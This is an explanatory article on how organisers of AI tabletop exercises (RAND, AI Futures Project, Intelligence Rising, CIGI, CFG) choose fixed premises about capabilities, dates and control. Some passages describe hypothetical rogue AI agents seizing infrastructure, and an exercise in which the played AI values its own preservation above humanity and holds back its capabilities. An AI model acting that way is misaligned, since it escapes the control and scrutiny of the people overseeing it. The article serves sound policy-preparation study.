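# Fixed premises about powerful AI in tabletop exercises: how organisers choose them and what participants do with them

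## What a tabletop exercise is, and what its organisers assume about AI

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding fictional situation. Armed forces, emergency services and businesses use these exercises to practise decisions that would be dangerous or expensive to practise in real conditions. Researchers have run them on artificial intelligence since at least 2017. Some of these AI exercises begin with the premise that an AI system with certain abilities exists from a certain date, which nobody in the room can check. The participants then have to decide what their government or company should do about the system, whether or not they think it is likely to exist.

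Tabletop exercises are a type of wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) notes that wargaming has no single agreed definition, and uses one in which events shape the players' decisions and those decisions shape events. The term "tabletop exercise" is also used loosely. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tabletop exercises from shorter "decision games", in which a facilitator gives a group a prompt and some questions for an hour or two and the answers usually don't affect the story. By that standard, some well-known tabletop exercises on AI are closer to decision games. Whether the players' choices can change what happens next matters more than what the exercise is called.

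### The parts of an exercise

Robot Insurgency, an exercise designed at the US research organisation RAND, is short enough to show all the parts of a tabletop exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run had 11 to 14 participants, some of them serving or former US officials and others analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

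The scenario is the fictional situation and its background, in this case a large cyberattack on the United States. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They represent the interests of their assigned office but do not have to imitate anyone who has actually held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, chairs the meeting and draws out the discussion.

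The exercise is played in turns. In each turn, participants receive new information, discuss it and make decisions. In the first, an expert tells the group that someone has attacked autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The briefing includes a fictional intelligence assessment that reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who did it, and the group discusses who might be responsible, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. The second turn is set a week later. The participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and the group must again decide what to do.

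Adjudication means deciding the consequences of the players' actions, by rule, dice or judgement. Robot Insurgency needs very little, because RAND's team wrote both turns beforehand and the group gets the same second briefing whatever it recommended in the first turn. Other exercises depend on adjudication heavily. The UK Ministry of Defence considers good adjudication the key to a successful wargame, but warns that the adjudicator can become the dominant player.

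The exercise ends with a debrief after the second turn, in which the facilitator asks participants to look back on their first responses. In some runs of RAND's series, participants also consider what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion throughout, and analysts later compare the notes from several runs.

### What a premise is

A premise is something the organisers declare true for the exercise and do not let participants dispute during play. The central premise of Robot Insurgency is that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack. Once the briefing reveals this, participants have to reason from it for the rest of the session, whether or not they believe it.

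A premise is easy to confuse with the information that players receive during play, which can come late or be false. Robot Insurgency stipulates from the start that AI agents carried out the attack, but players find this out only in the second turn. A group that blamed a foreign state in the first turn would have been wrong, because the facts of the fictional world did not change between turns. In Two Moonshots, another scenario in the same RAND series, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months, while an American company seeking Washington's support claims that it already has AGI. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, describes the company's success as only a claim, and says that the need for a credible way to verify such claims came up across six runs.

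An exercise also has rules, which govern what players may do and how the organisers work out the results. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between AI developers, limited each team to two policy actions per turn in its first tabletop version. That rule involves no premise about AI. The same game has a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. The tree is a rule, because it determines what teams can research next, but it is also a premise about how AI develops. A player who thinks the order is wrong cannot act on that opinion.

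A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. An organiser can stipulate that a powerful AI system exists in 2027 without thinking it probable. The UK Ministry of Defence says of wargames in general that they can show an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. An exercise's premise is closer to a forecast when a forecasting group takes it from its own published scenario, as the AI Futures Project does. Even then, playing through the scenario provides no further evidence that its starting point will occur.

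"Powerful AI exists" is too vague a premise for an exercise. Before the first briefing, the organisers have to decide, or deliberately leave open, what the system can do, when it exists, who has it, what aims it has, and what else in the world has changed. Each of these can vary independently. An exercise could keep the rogue agents of Robot Insurgency but move them to 2035, or keep the date but put the agents under a government's command. Either change would give the participants a different problem.

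### Why premises about AI are disputed

Players who accept that "AGI has arrived" may still disagree about what the system can do, because the term has several definitions. Smith and colleagues describe two approaches. Under the first, AGI is a technology that performs every intellectual task a person can, at human level or better. The second is based on an AI's ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. A system that was extraordinarily good at AI research might fit only the second, because it could improve itself very fast while still being worse than people at many ordinary jobs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly avoid the term and prefer "radically transformative AI", which they define as AI whose effect on society is on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In their game, AGI has the narrower meaning of an agent that pursues goals, and it is one of two systems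 at the top of the technology tree. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a broad set of specialised services with no single general agent among them.

The date is disputed partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest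 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed much earlier dates on its list of AGI questions in July 2026: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The AI Futures Project tracks AI "time horizons" instead. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), puts their doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Deriving a date for AGI from this trend requires an assumption about how long a time horizon would indicate AGI.

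The medians run from 2028 to 2050, but some of that gap comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement about the speed of progress. These dates also don't apply to every exercise. Neither the rogue agents of Robot Insurgency nor an AI that only writes software better than any person has to meet the institute's definition, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 could find either of them plausible much sooner.

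Organisers' assumptions about who will control a powerful AI system can go out of date quickly. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the first structured version of their game in 2019, they saw research talent gathering at one company, DeepMind, and assumed that talent was what concentrated power. Strong competitors then appeared, and the group came to see computing power as the dominant factor. They still expect very few companies, and the states that govern them, to steer the technology.

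There is even less information about the system's alignment, the degree to which it pursues the aims its developers intend. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a loss of control would look like, but they chose to study the risk because it could be large.

The easiest assumptions for organisers to leave unexamined are those about the rest of the world. RAND's participants assume that technology and geopolitics are much as they are today, apart from changes the scenario specifies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that AI can badly destabilise societies well before its most advanced forms arrive. If they are right, a very powerful system is unlikely to exist in a world otherwise like today's, and the more powerful the system, the less likely this becomes.

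### From political games to the Day After format

RAND has been putting experts into fictional crises since the 1950s. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) reviews five years of RAND's work on using such games to study foreign affairs. Players represented the governments of countries where they had lived and whose ruling groups they knew. Goldhamer and Speier saw three uses for the method: education, testing strategies before real events did, and finding problems for research. Bloomfield (1959) noted in *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College that November, that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games.

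RAND's AGI exercises are based on a format from a nuclear proliferation study for the US Air Force, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) describe in *"The Day After..." Study*. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. "The Day Of" presented a critical change in the nuclear situation, "The Day After" followed the use of a nuclear weapon, and "The Day Before" went back months or years to ask what policy could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. 239 people took part in at least one of the four scenarios.

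The team had considered and rejected a two-sided game in which one group would play the United States and another a new nuclear power. Each game might have unfolded differently, which would have made the groups' policies hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the participants. A scripted crisis solves both problems, but it also prevents the players from moving the story away from what its writers assumed.

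RAND later adapted the format to attacks on information systems, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, and then to AGI. The AGI version keeps the advisers and the worsening crisis, but only some runs keep the step back in time. The new subject makes a larger difference than these changes. Participants in 1993 already knew what a nuclear weapon does, and the organisers had to invent who would have one and who would use it. Organisers of an AGI exercise also have to invent what the technology can do.

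### Three exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence runs the Day After AGI series. The exercises last two hours, suit 10 to 16 people and require no preparation, so that the team can repeat them with many groups of policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per run. On an undated page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND cites "hundreds" of simulations without a breakdown.

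The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group, best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past participants include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside groups can run the exercise themselves or ask the project to run it for them. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

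Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. Teams play states and technology companies, choose policies, and divide their research effort among possible AI advances. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, or roughly four and a half hours a game. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be well informed and worried about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as think tanks, university courses and student societies, and usually had 8 to 12 players. Four of those 38 were for AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included some people who worked on AI or were training to.

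The three fix different parts of the premise. Robot Insurgency stands for the RAND series here, since the details vary by scenario.

| Part of the premise | Robot Insurgency (RAND) | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Spread through computer systems worldwide and seize vehicles, robots and factories | Write software better than any human programmer, which speeds up AI research | Advance by levels up to radically transformative AI |
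| When it exists | Late 2025 to early 2026 | April 2027 | Depends on the teams' research choices |
| Who holds it | Nobody | A US company, and China, which has stolen a copy | Whichever team develops it |
| What aims it has | Unknown to the players | Human intentions in some runs, others in the rest | The facilitator helps decide how safe it is |
| What else has changed | Little, unless the scenario specifies it | The race between the US and China is already close | Earlier AI applications cause harms that players can try to reduce |

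Intelligence Rising is the only one of these exercises in which no powerful AI system exists when play begins. Its designers instead fix the path, assuming that such systems are possible and that steady research leads to them. A player who doubts this has to accept as much as one who doubts the April 2027 premise, though the doubt may take longer to emerge.

### What the purpose asks of the premise

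How much a weak premise matters depends on what the organisers want from the exercise. Bartels (2020), whose scheme Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy. Organisers use system exploration games to draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop, and alternative conditions games to see how decisions change with circumstances. They use innovation games to look for options that break with existing policy, and evaluation games to judge what the players did against some standard.

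The accuracy of the premise matters least in an innovation game. If a far-fetched crisis prompts somebody to think of a useful backup system for the power grid, the idea can be judged on its merits afterwards. System exploration needs a premise that raises the right problem and is definite enough for experts to reason about, but a date that is wrong by some years may do little harm. RAND's series is mostly of this kind, since its questions are about which issues a crisis would raise and which capabilities and plans officials would want. In a comparison of conditions, the premise is itself under study, so the organisers must change one part and keep the other four the same, or they will not know which change made the difference.

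The organisers' assumptions about the AI matter most when participants are evaluated. An assessor might mark a group down for failing to disconnect a set of data centres. That criticism is fair only if disconnecting them would have stopped the AI, which depends on what the organisers assumed.

All four kinds of game collect evidence. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, which carries a different danger, that players may mistake the premise for a finding.

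*Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Neither kind of question can establish what a technology can do. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks points out that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and the same is true of an AI system that exists only in a briefing. Repeating the exercise would reveal a good deal about the participants but nothing about whether the system could do what the briefing claims.

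## How organisers choose the system, the date and the surrounding world

Some organisers base their imaginary AI's capabilities on the problem they want participants to discuss. Others take the system from a forecast. Either way, they still have to decide when it exists and what the rest of the world looks like by then. These choices often have little to do with how likely the organisers think the resulting scenario is.

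### The system and its holder

RAND's team wanted an exercise about a crisis. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop through incidents that demand a response, and doubt that the government will deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. An exercise built on this view needs an AI that can cause an incident serious enough to bring the president's senior advisers together. For Robot Insurgency, the team had in mind a massive cyberattack carried out with AI and a loss of control over the AI itself. It considered these risks related because a rogue agent would run on computer systems and, at least at first, could act only through them.

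One scenario could therefore cover both risks, but only with a particular kind of AI. In the first turn, the attack has to look like something a state or a terrorist group might have done, or participants would have little to argue about. In the second turn, the AI agents have to be beyond anyone's control. Other scenarios in the series assume weaker or stronger systems, depending on the problem.

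The AI Futures Project took its system from *AI 2027*. The "superhuman coder" matters in that scenario mostly for what it helps to build next. In *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of the underlying model at 30 times human thinking speed. They guess that this would quadruple the rate at which the company improves its algorithms. They attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so overall progress would roughly double.

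China also starts the exercise with the system, because the organisers think it unlikely that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop Chinese theft. In the written scenario, China steals an earlier model, Agent-2, and the superhuman coder runs on its successor. The exercise gives China a copy of the coder, which puts the Chinese players closer to the frontier of AI development than their counterparts in the scenario.

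In Intelligence Rising, the teams competing for the most advanced AI represent only two states and two technology companies. Its designers tried other teams in the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor govern those who did had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. A facilitator who already believes that small actors don't matter will tend to decide that their actions achieve little, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They acknowledge that start-ups, which appear in the game only as external shocks, have produced many of the best AI products.

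### The date

RAND sets its scenario 12 to 18 months after the date of each session, because AI is improving so fast that the team wants to know what a crisis would look like soon. The near date also makes the responses RAND collects more useful. If the fictional government has the same tools as the real one, and officials say they would need a faster way to trace an AI attack, the real government can start work on the problem immediately.

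Robot Insurgency departs slightly from the rule because its crisis, set around the turn of 2026, was less than a year away for most participants. The team may have fixed the date when it wrote the scenario and run the exercise some months later.

The AI Futures Project starts its exercise at a fixed date, April 2027, which it describes as the last period in its scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks that the race to AGI is tightening and that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates AI research engineering. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, and it lets the players decide what happens.

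These are reasons to think the world could reach a superhuman coder without a political upheaval on the way, but they would apply about as well to a coder built in 2028. The date is based on the project's separate forecast of AI capabilities. The project had also already run more than a dozen tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027* and drew on them for the story, so the scenario isn't independent of the exercise.

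When a scenario has a fixed date, later groups play it with less time left before that date. If the date is April 2027, a group that played in April 2025 would have been looking two years ahead, while a group playing in October 2026 has six months to go and can compare the briefing with the AI products it already uses. A rolling date, such as "two years from now", moves forward with each session, so an organiser could run the same scenario for a decade without having to admit that the crisis hadn't happened on time.

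Intelligence Rising sets no arrival date for powerful AI, but its designers had to choose how fast AI would progress. In 2019 they made it faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, though they did not mean to persuade anyone that the game's timetable was accurate. They also wanted to keep the geopolitics familiar. Each turn covers two years, with a US election every second turn, so four turns cover eight years. Slower progress would take the game further into the future, and players would have to negotiate for governments they could not picture.

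The first of these reasons is fair for a teaching game but would be a poor one for a game meant to collect evidence about the speed of AI, because the designers built the conclusion into the game.

Organisers choose how far into the crisis to begin separately from the calendar date. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog's notes on older RAND papers about gaming, summarises Peter deLeon's 1973 distinction between two methods. With a "scenario goad", the written scenario has already brought the crisis to the point where the players must act. With a "control goad", the players start earlier and have more freedom, and the organisers step in if the players are too cautious. DeLeon thought the first method suited less knowledgeable players, such as students, while professionals could bring a crisis to life themselves.

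Robot Insurgency uses the scenario goad, although its players included former deputy secretaries. A two-hour session with no preparation hardly allows anything else, and no official has professional experience of rogue AI agents. The drawback is that participants have no chance to prevent the attack, whatever they might have done about it a year earlier.

### Several premises, or one's own

An organiser who is unsure of the premise can offer more than one. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers built their scenarios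 from three questions about 2030:

- how far AI has advanced, from barely at all to superintelligence (five answers)
- whether people can reliably control it (two answers)
- whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier (three answers)

The workshop used five of the 30 possible combinations. In the first, AI has stalled. In the second, it is advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it in dangerous ways. The other three involve superintelligence: two or more controllable systems, a single controllable system, or at least one system that nobody can control.

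The organisers favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They left out human-level AGI, reasoning that many copies running at high speed would soon lead to superintelligence. They kept controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, though they consider human control of such a system highly unlikely if it arrives soon. None of the five scenarios fits the view that AGI will stay at roughly human level for ten years.

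The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considered many more combinations. It wrote reference scenarios for policymakers rather than a script for one exercise, but an organiser could use any of them as a briefing. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement restricting AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

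The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, each with two endings and a list of its assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, AI companies run out of good training data, and AI agents keep failing at long tasks. Adoption is slow, and investors lose interest. A trade war between the United States and China makes data centres more expensive, and by 2027 few people still talk about an AI arms race. The economy and politics change along with the AI, and a briefing about a single crisis seldom has room to cover all three.

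CFG decided against assigning probabilities to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about each possible future and the decisions leading to it. It warned that one or two months of AI news can substantially change where a scenario seems to be heading. It worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise the drafts to account for new Chinese models.

Using several premises makes it obvious to participants that the organisers are not predicting any one of them, but running five scenarios in a day leaves much less time for each than a session devoted to one. Agreement between different organisers means less than it might seem to, because they consult each other. For example, CFG's 20 outside experts included a RAND researcher, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the CIGI report.

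Organisers can also let participants write the premise. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a workshop template, gives each person 75 minutes to describe how AGI arrives "in year X" and what happens afterwards. They choose the date, the developer, how far its rivals lag behind, what goals the system has and whether anyone steals it. According to the instructions, participants should give their best guess, even though any forecast this specific will be inaccurate.

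Even here the organisers supply part of the premise. They suggest a demanding definition of AGI, a system as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task and also faster and cheaper. They also assume that somebody will eventually build one, so a participant who thinks nobody will has no year to write down. If participants each write their own scenario, the group still has to pick one before it can play a shared game.

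| Exercise | Start date relative to play | Capability | Holder | What the organisers hold constant | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 12 to 18 months ahead as a rule; less than a year in most runs | Agents that spread worldwide and seize machines | Nobody | Technology, politics and known vulnerabilities, unless the scenario changes them | AI is improving fast, so a crisis could come soon |
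| AI Futures Project | Fixed at April 2027 | Superhuman coder | A US company, and China with a stolen copy | No major government intervention yet; weak company security | The last point that feels close to a robust prediction |
| Intelligence Rising | Near the present, then two years per turn | Rises towards radically transformative AI | Two states and two companies compete | Broadly familiar geopolitics | To make players consider faster progress, and keep the world recognisable |
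| CIGI and Privy Council Office | 2030, nearly five years ahead | From roughly today's AI to superintelligence | One, two or many developers | Most of the background, which the scenarios leave unspecified | Extreme cases are harder and more neglected |
| CFG scenarios | From 2025 to about 2029 or later | From a plateau to superintelligence | Varies | Nothing across the whole set | To test policies against a range of futures |
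| Workshop template | The participant decides | AGI, with a suggested definition | The participant decides | Only that somebody eventually builds AGI | Specific scenarios bring out disagreements |

### Plausible, most likely and median dates

The dates in the table are claims of different strengths. A plausible date is one that a reasonable person cannot rule out. The most likely date, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

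The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031. The remaining 45% is spread thinly over later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Forecasts of this kind often have a long tail, because the event can't happen before today but could easily be decades away.

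The authors behind *AI 2027* disagreed somewhat about when AGI would arrive, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" and that their median was somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI would probably arrive later than in the scenario. These estimates are for AGI rather than the superhuman coder that opens the exercise, but the coder's date belongs to the same timetable. Participants who hear only that 2027 is the forecasters' best guess could easily mistake it for the median.

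A whole scenario is also much less likely to be right than its date alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for instance, describe a particular type of government contract in the story to be concrete, but say they are not at all confident that it is the most likely arrangement. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

For some purposes a plausible date is enough. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the consequences would be so large that governments would be irresponsible not to have plans. If governments can do something useful in advance, that is a good reason to spend a day on the possibility, though not to prefer 2030 to any other date with a similar probability. A plausible date is also enough for RAND, whose team wants officials to prepare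 for a crisis in the next 18 months. Officials might sensibly do so even if they don't expect one.

### Credibility and relevance

If the date doesn't have to be likely, organisers need some other test of a good premise. In 1967 H. A. DeWeerd, who wrote about scenarios at RAND, discussed two tests, credibility, so that participants can take the scenario seriously, and relevance, so that it raises the question the organisers want to study. According to the summary in *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, he recognised that the two can conflict when a game is meant to answer a specific research question. He accepted that relevance may sometimes have to take priority, but recommended that the designers then tell participants what they had sacrificed.

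CFG openly left out a future it thought plausible, in which companies release very powerful AI models for anyone to download and large-scale misuse does not follow. It did so "not because it is unlikely", but because policymakers have more to prepare for when misuse does follow. CIGI included a controllable superintelligence for a similar reason. Both organisers chose the future they thought more useful to discuss, whatever its probability.

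Credibility also depends on who is playing. Two of the four groups that played Robot Insurgency included current or former senior officials in roles they knew from experience. They would quickly notice if the meeting ran unrealistically, but might be less sure whether AI agents could take over a factory. Keeping the government as it is and inventing the AI gives these players a believable setting for an AI they can't judge. AI engineers might instead notice flaws in the AI and be less sure whether the meeting was realistic.

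Some organisers could easily follow DeWeerd's advice about disclosure. The AI Futures Project could open a session by telling players that its founders expected AGI to come somewhat later than in the scenario. Disclosure would be harder for Intelligence Rising, whose designers sped up progress so that players would begin to wonder whether AI might move faster than they had thought. Telling players at the start that the game runs faster than the designers' own estimates would weaken that effect.

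In 1974 DeWeerd proposed reducing the conflict by having scenario writers build the background first, from current trends, and then look for the crises most likely to arise in it. Writers usually start with the crisis and then invent a background that makes it seem reasonable. CFG's method is fairly close to this proposal, while Robot Insurgency follows the practice he criticised. The blog's author points out that DeWeerd's approach is difficult in practice because whoever pays for a game nearly always arrives with the problem already chosen. The background then has to fit the crisis, and the organisers should at least check that it does.

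### What else would have changed

CFG made this check on pairs and triplets of assumptions. For example, it ruled out combining these three: there is no international agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. With an agreement, the last two could both hold, because the front-runner could be an international consortium. CFG also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China before AI can automate AI research, because it judged that governments would not give AI such priority without the prospect of runaway gains. This is a debatable political judgement rather than a contradiction. Governments could start racing well before then because they expect automated research.

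*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, sets out a more general test. A writer has to ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. The project devised the test for policy proposals and found a mistake in its own work by using it. A draft scenario had the United States and China agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would have needed technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist, so the project added a crash programme to develop it.

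The same questions apply to a premise. For example, organisers might tell a group playing in October 2026 that the AI Futures Project's superhuman coder will exist next year, with a stolen copy in China.

Little needs to change politically in that time, so the president, the alliances and most laws can stay the same. But the company must already have its data centres or be close to finishing them. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has spent $100 billion on a network that draws two gigawatts of power. Systems nearly as good as the coder must also be in use already, at least inside the company. Programmers elsewhere, and hackers, would probably be using slightly weaker ones.

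If the coder arrives in ten years, the United States will have held two more presidential elections. The AI Futures Project raises the possibility that, on longer timelines, China may have built its own supply chain for advanced chips. It would then depend less on American technology and might not need to steal the coder. Businesses would have had ten years to adopt weaker AI, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect to bring unprecedented changes even if AI had stopped improving in 2026. There might also be a treaty and the means to verify it.

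If the organisers chose a distant date, they would also have to explain the delay. Perhaps the companies ran out of data and money, as in CFG's "Plateau", or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips, or governments agreed to slow down. Each cause would produce a different world, so the premise "a superhuman coder in 2036" is incomplete without one. The organisers would therefore have to invent much more than for a near date, even though a distant date may sound more cautious.

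For this reason, changing the date isn't quite as easy as Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest. They say their workshop could have used 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030, and that this would only have changed how probable each level of AI was. That is true of their 30 combinations, but only because they leave out energy, robotics, geopolitics and most other things that would be different in 2035.

A near date creates its own problem. RAND instructs participants to assume that known vulnerabilities are comparable to today's, in a world where AI agents can break into computer systems everywhere. But if such agents exist, slightly weaker ones very likely existed a few months earlier. Criminals and spies would have used them to break in, and defenders would have used them to find the holes first, so some vulnerabilities would have gone and new ones would have appeared. If this objection is right, a near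 date with an unchanged world is incoherent rather than just unlikely.

That goes too far, because a powerful AI could exist in a world much like today's. The AI might have improved so suddenly that nobody had time to react to its weaker predecessors. Or its developer might have kept it secret, as in *AI 2027*, where the leading company cites the danger of its research AI as a reason not to inform the public. Some vulnerabilities would also persist because they take a long time to fix. A water company that learns of a weakness in its control systems, for example, may need years to replace them. But suddenness and secrecy are further assumptions about AI, and a participant who is told only that the world is much the same as today accepts one of them without knowing it.

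Organisers usually defend an unchanged world on practical grounds, and this defence predates the AI exercises. In the 1960s Robert Levine, a critic of RAND's crisis games, objected that scenarios far removed from the present were "ersatz history" and would bias the results. William Jones, who worked on the games, replied in 1964 that a useful scenario set three or four years ahead needed only today's newspapers and tomorrow's equipment. He thought the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute over Cyprus would probably still be there. He claimed only that the method was better than some alternatives, such as fighting the last war again. Intelligence Rising's designers reasoned in much the same way when they sped up progress to keep the geopolitics familiar.

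Jones was right about the quarrels, and his reply still works for the political side of an AI exercise. It works less well for the equipment, because a new missile leaves banks, factories and newspapers largely unchanged, while an AI that can run a factory would probably have changed many of them before the crisis began.

How much this matters depends on what participants are discussing. If they are deciding who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, today's government is the right background. If they conclude that the country could not defend its power grid, that conclusion assumes that the grid's defences have not improved while the attackers' AI has advanced rapidly. The conclusion might be too pessimistic, because defenders would have AI as well, or too optimistic, because there would be more robots and automated plants to seize. RAND could test how much the assumption affects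 participants' conclusions by telling half its groups that the defenders have had similar tools for six months.

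## How the assumed system is represented in play, and what players can check

The AI in a tabletop exercise is imaginary, so organisers must decide how it acts. Intelligence Rising uses a chart, dice and the facilitator's judgement. The AI Futures Project has one of the players act as the AI, while RAND writes the AI's actions into its briefings. The choice affects how much players can find out about the system before they have to decide how to respond.

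### Charts, cards and dice

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version of Intelligence Rising for eight players, who lead the US and Chinese governments and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. The game represents AI capabilities through a technology tree and product cards. Teams unlock later technologies on the tree by making progress on earlier ones, and can turn the technologies they have into products. Each product's card gives the technology it requires and its effect on the game's parameters.

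Every turn, each organisation divides a limited amount of AI "talent" between research and products, and rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. The success rule for those dice is a premise about AI research, though not an obvious one. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. One unit of talent then has a 17% chance of success, and four units have a 52% chance. If the rule required two sixes, four units would have a 13% chance and one unit would have none, so small developers could achieve nothing alone. If a player concluded from such a game that only the largest laboratories matter, that conclusion would come from the success rule.

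Avin and colleagues found that the number of options could overwhelm players as AI capabilities multiplied, and the online version that followed has a simpler tree with two "lanes", each rising through levels. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also added "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI applications that players can try to reduce. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on research about governing advanced AI.

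A chart at least makes the organisers' assumptions visible. Players who think AI will develop in a different order can see where they disagree and raise it afterwards. They can't see everything their rivals are doing, because a team may keep its policy actions or research secret and have the facilitator resolve them privately. Players who suspect a secret project could try espionage, but in the version that allows two policy actions per turn, this would presumably use one of them. Real governments have a similar problem, since finding out takes effort and may fail. The designers wanted the game to explore how people respond to suspected secret research, among other questions.

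### A person playing the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise uses a schedule for AI progress instead of the tree used in Intelligence Rising. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session with about a dozen participants in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems. The pace of improvement came from *AI 2027*. Players in Intelligence Rising must invest in research to get advanced AI, but in this exercise it arrives by default and the players have to respond.

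Adler's first task was to roll dice for the AI's values. The AI he rolled was not evil, but it would put its own preservation above doing right by humanity if it had to choose. He says he and the exercise's organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the dice represent that uncertainty. Rolling dice also prevents the organisers from choosing the values for a particular session, which is useful when many players already know their opinions about AI risk.

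Even if a die roll determines the system's values, the organisers have to decide what each result means. If five faces stood for dangerous values and one for safe values, they would be setting the risk of misalignment at 83%. A player who sees a single roll can't tell whether the odds were reasonable, but the organisers could announce them.

The other players may have to infer the AI's values from its behaviour. Players describe one session in which the American AI was aligned, but the others at the table didn't know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it openly said that it was holding back, which they took as a sign of misalignment. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Researchers in a real laboratory might have examined the system's internal workings or run it thousands of times under different conditions,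 but the players could only talk to the person playing it.

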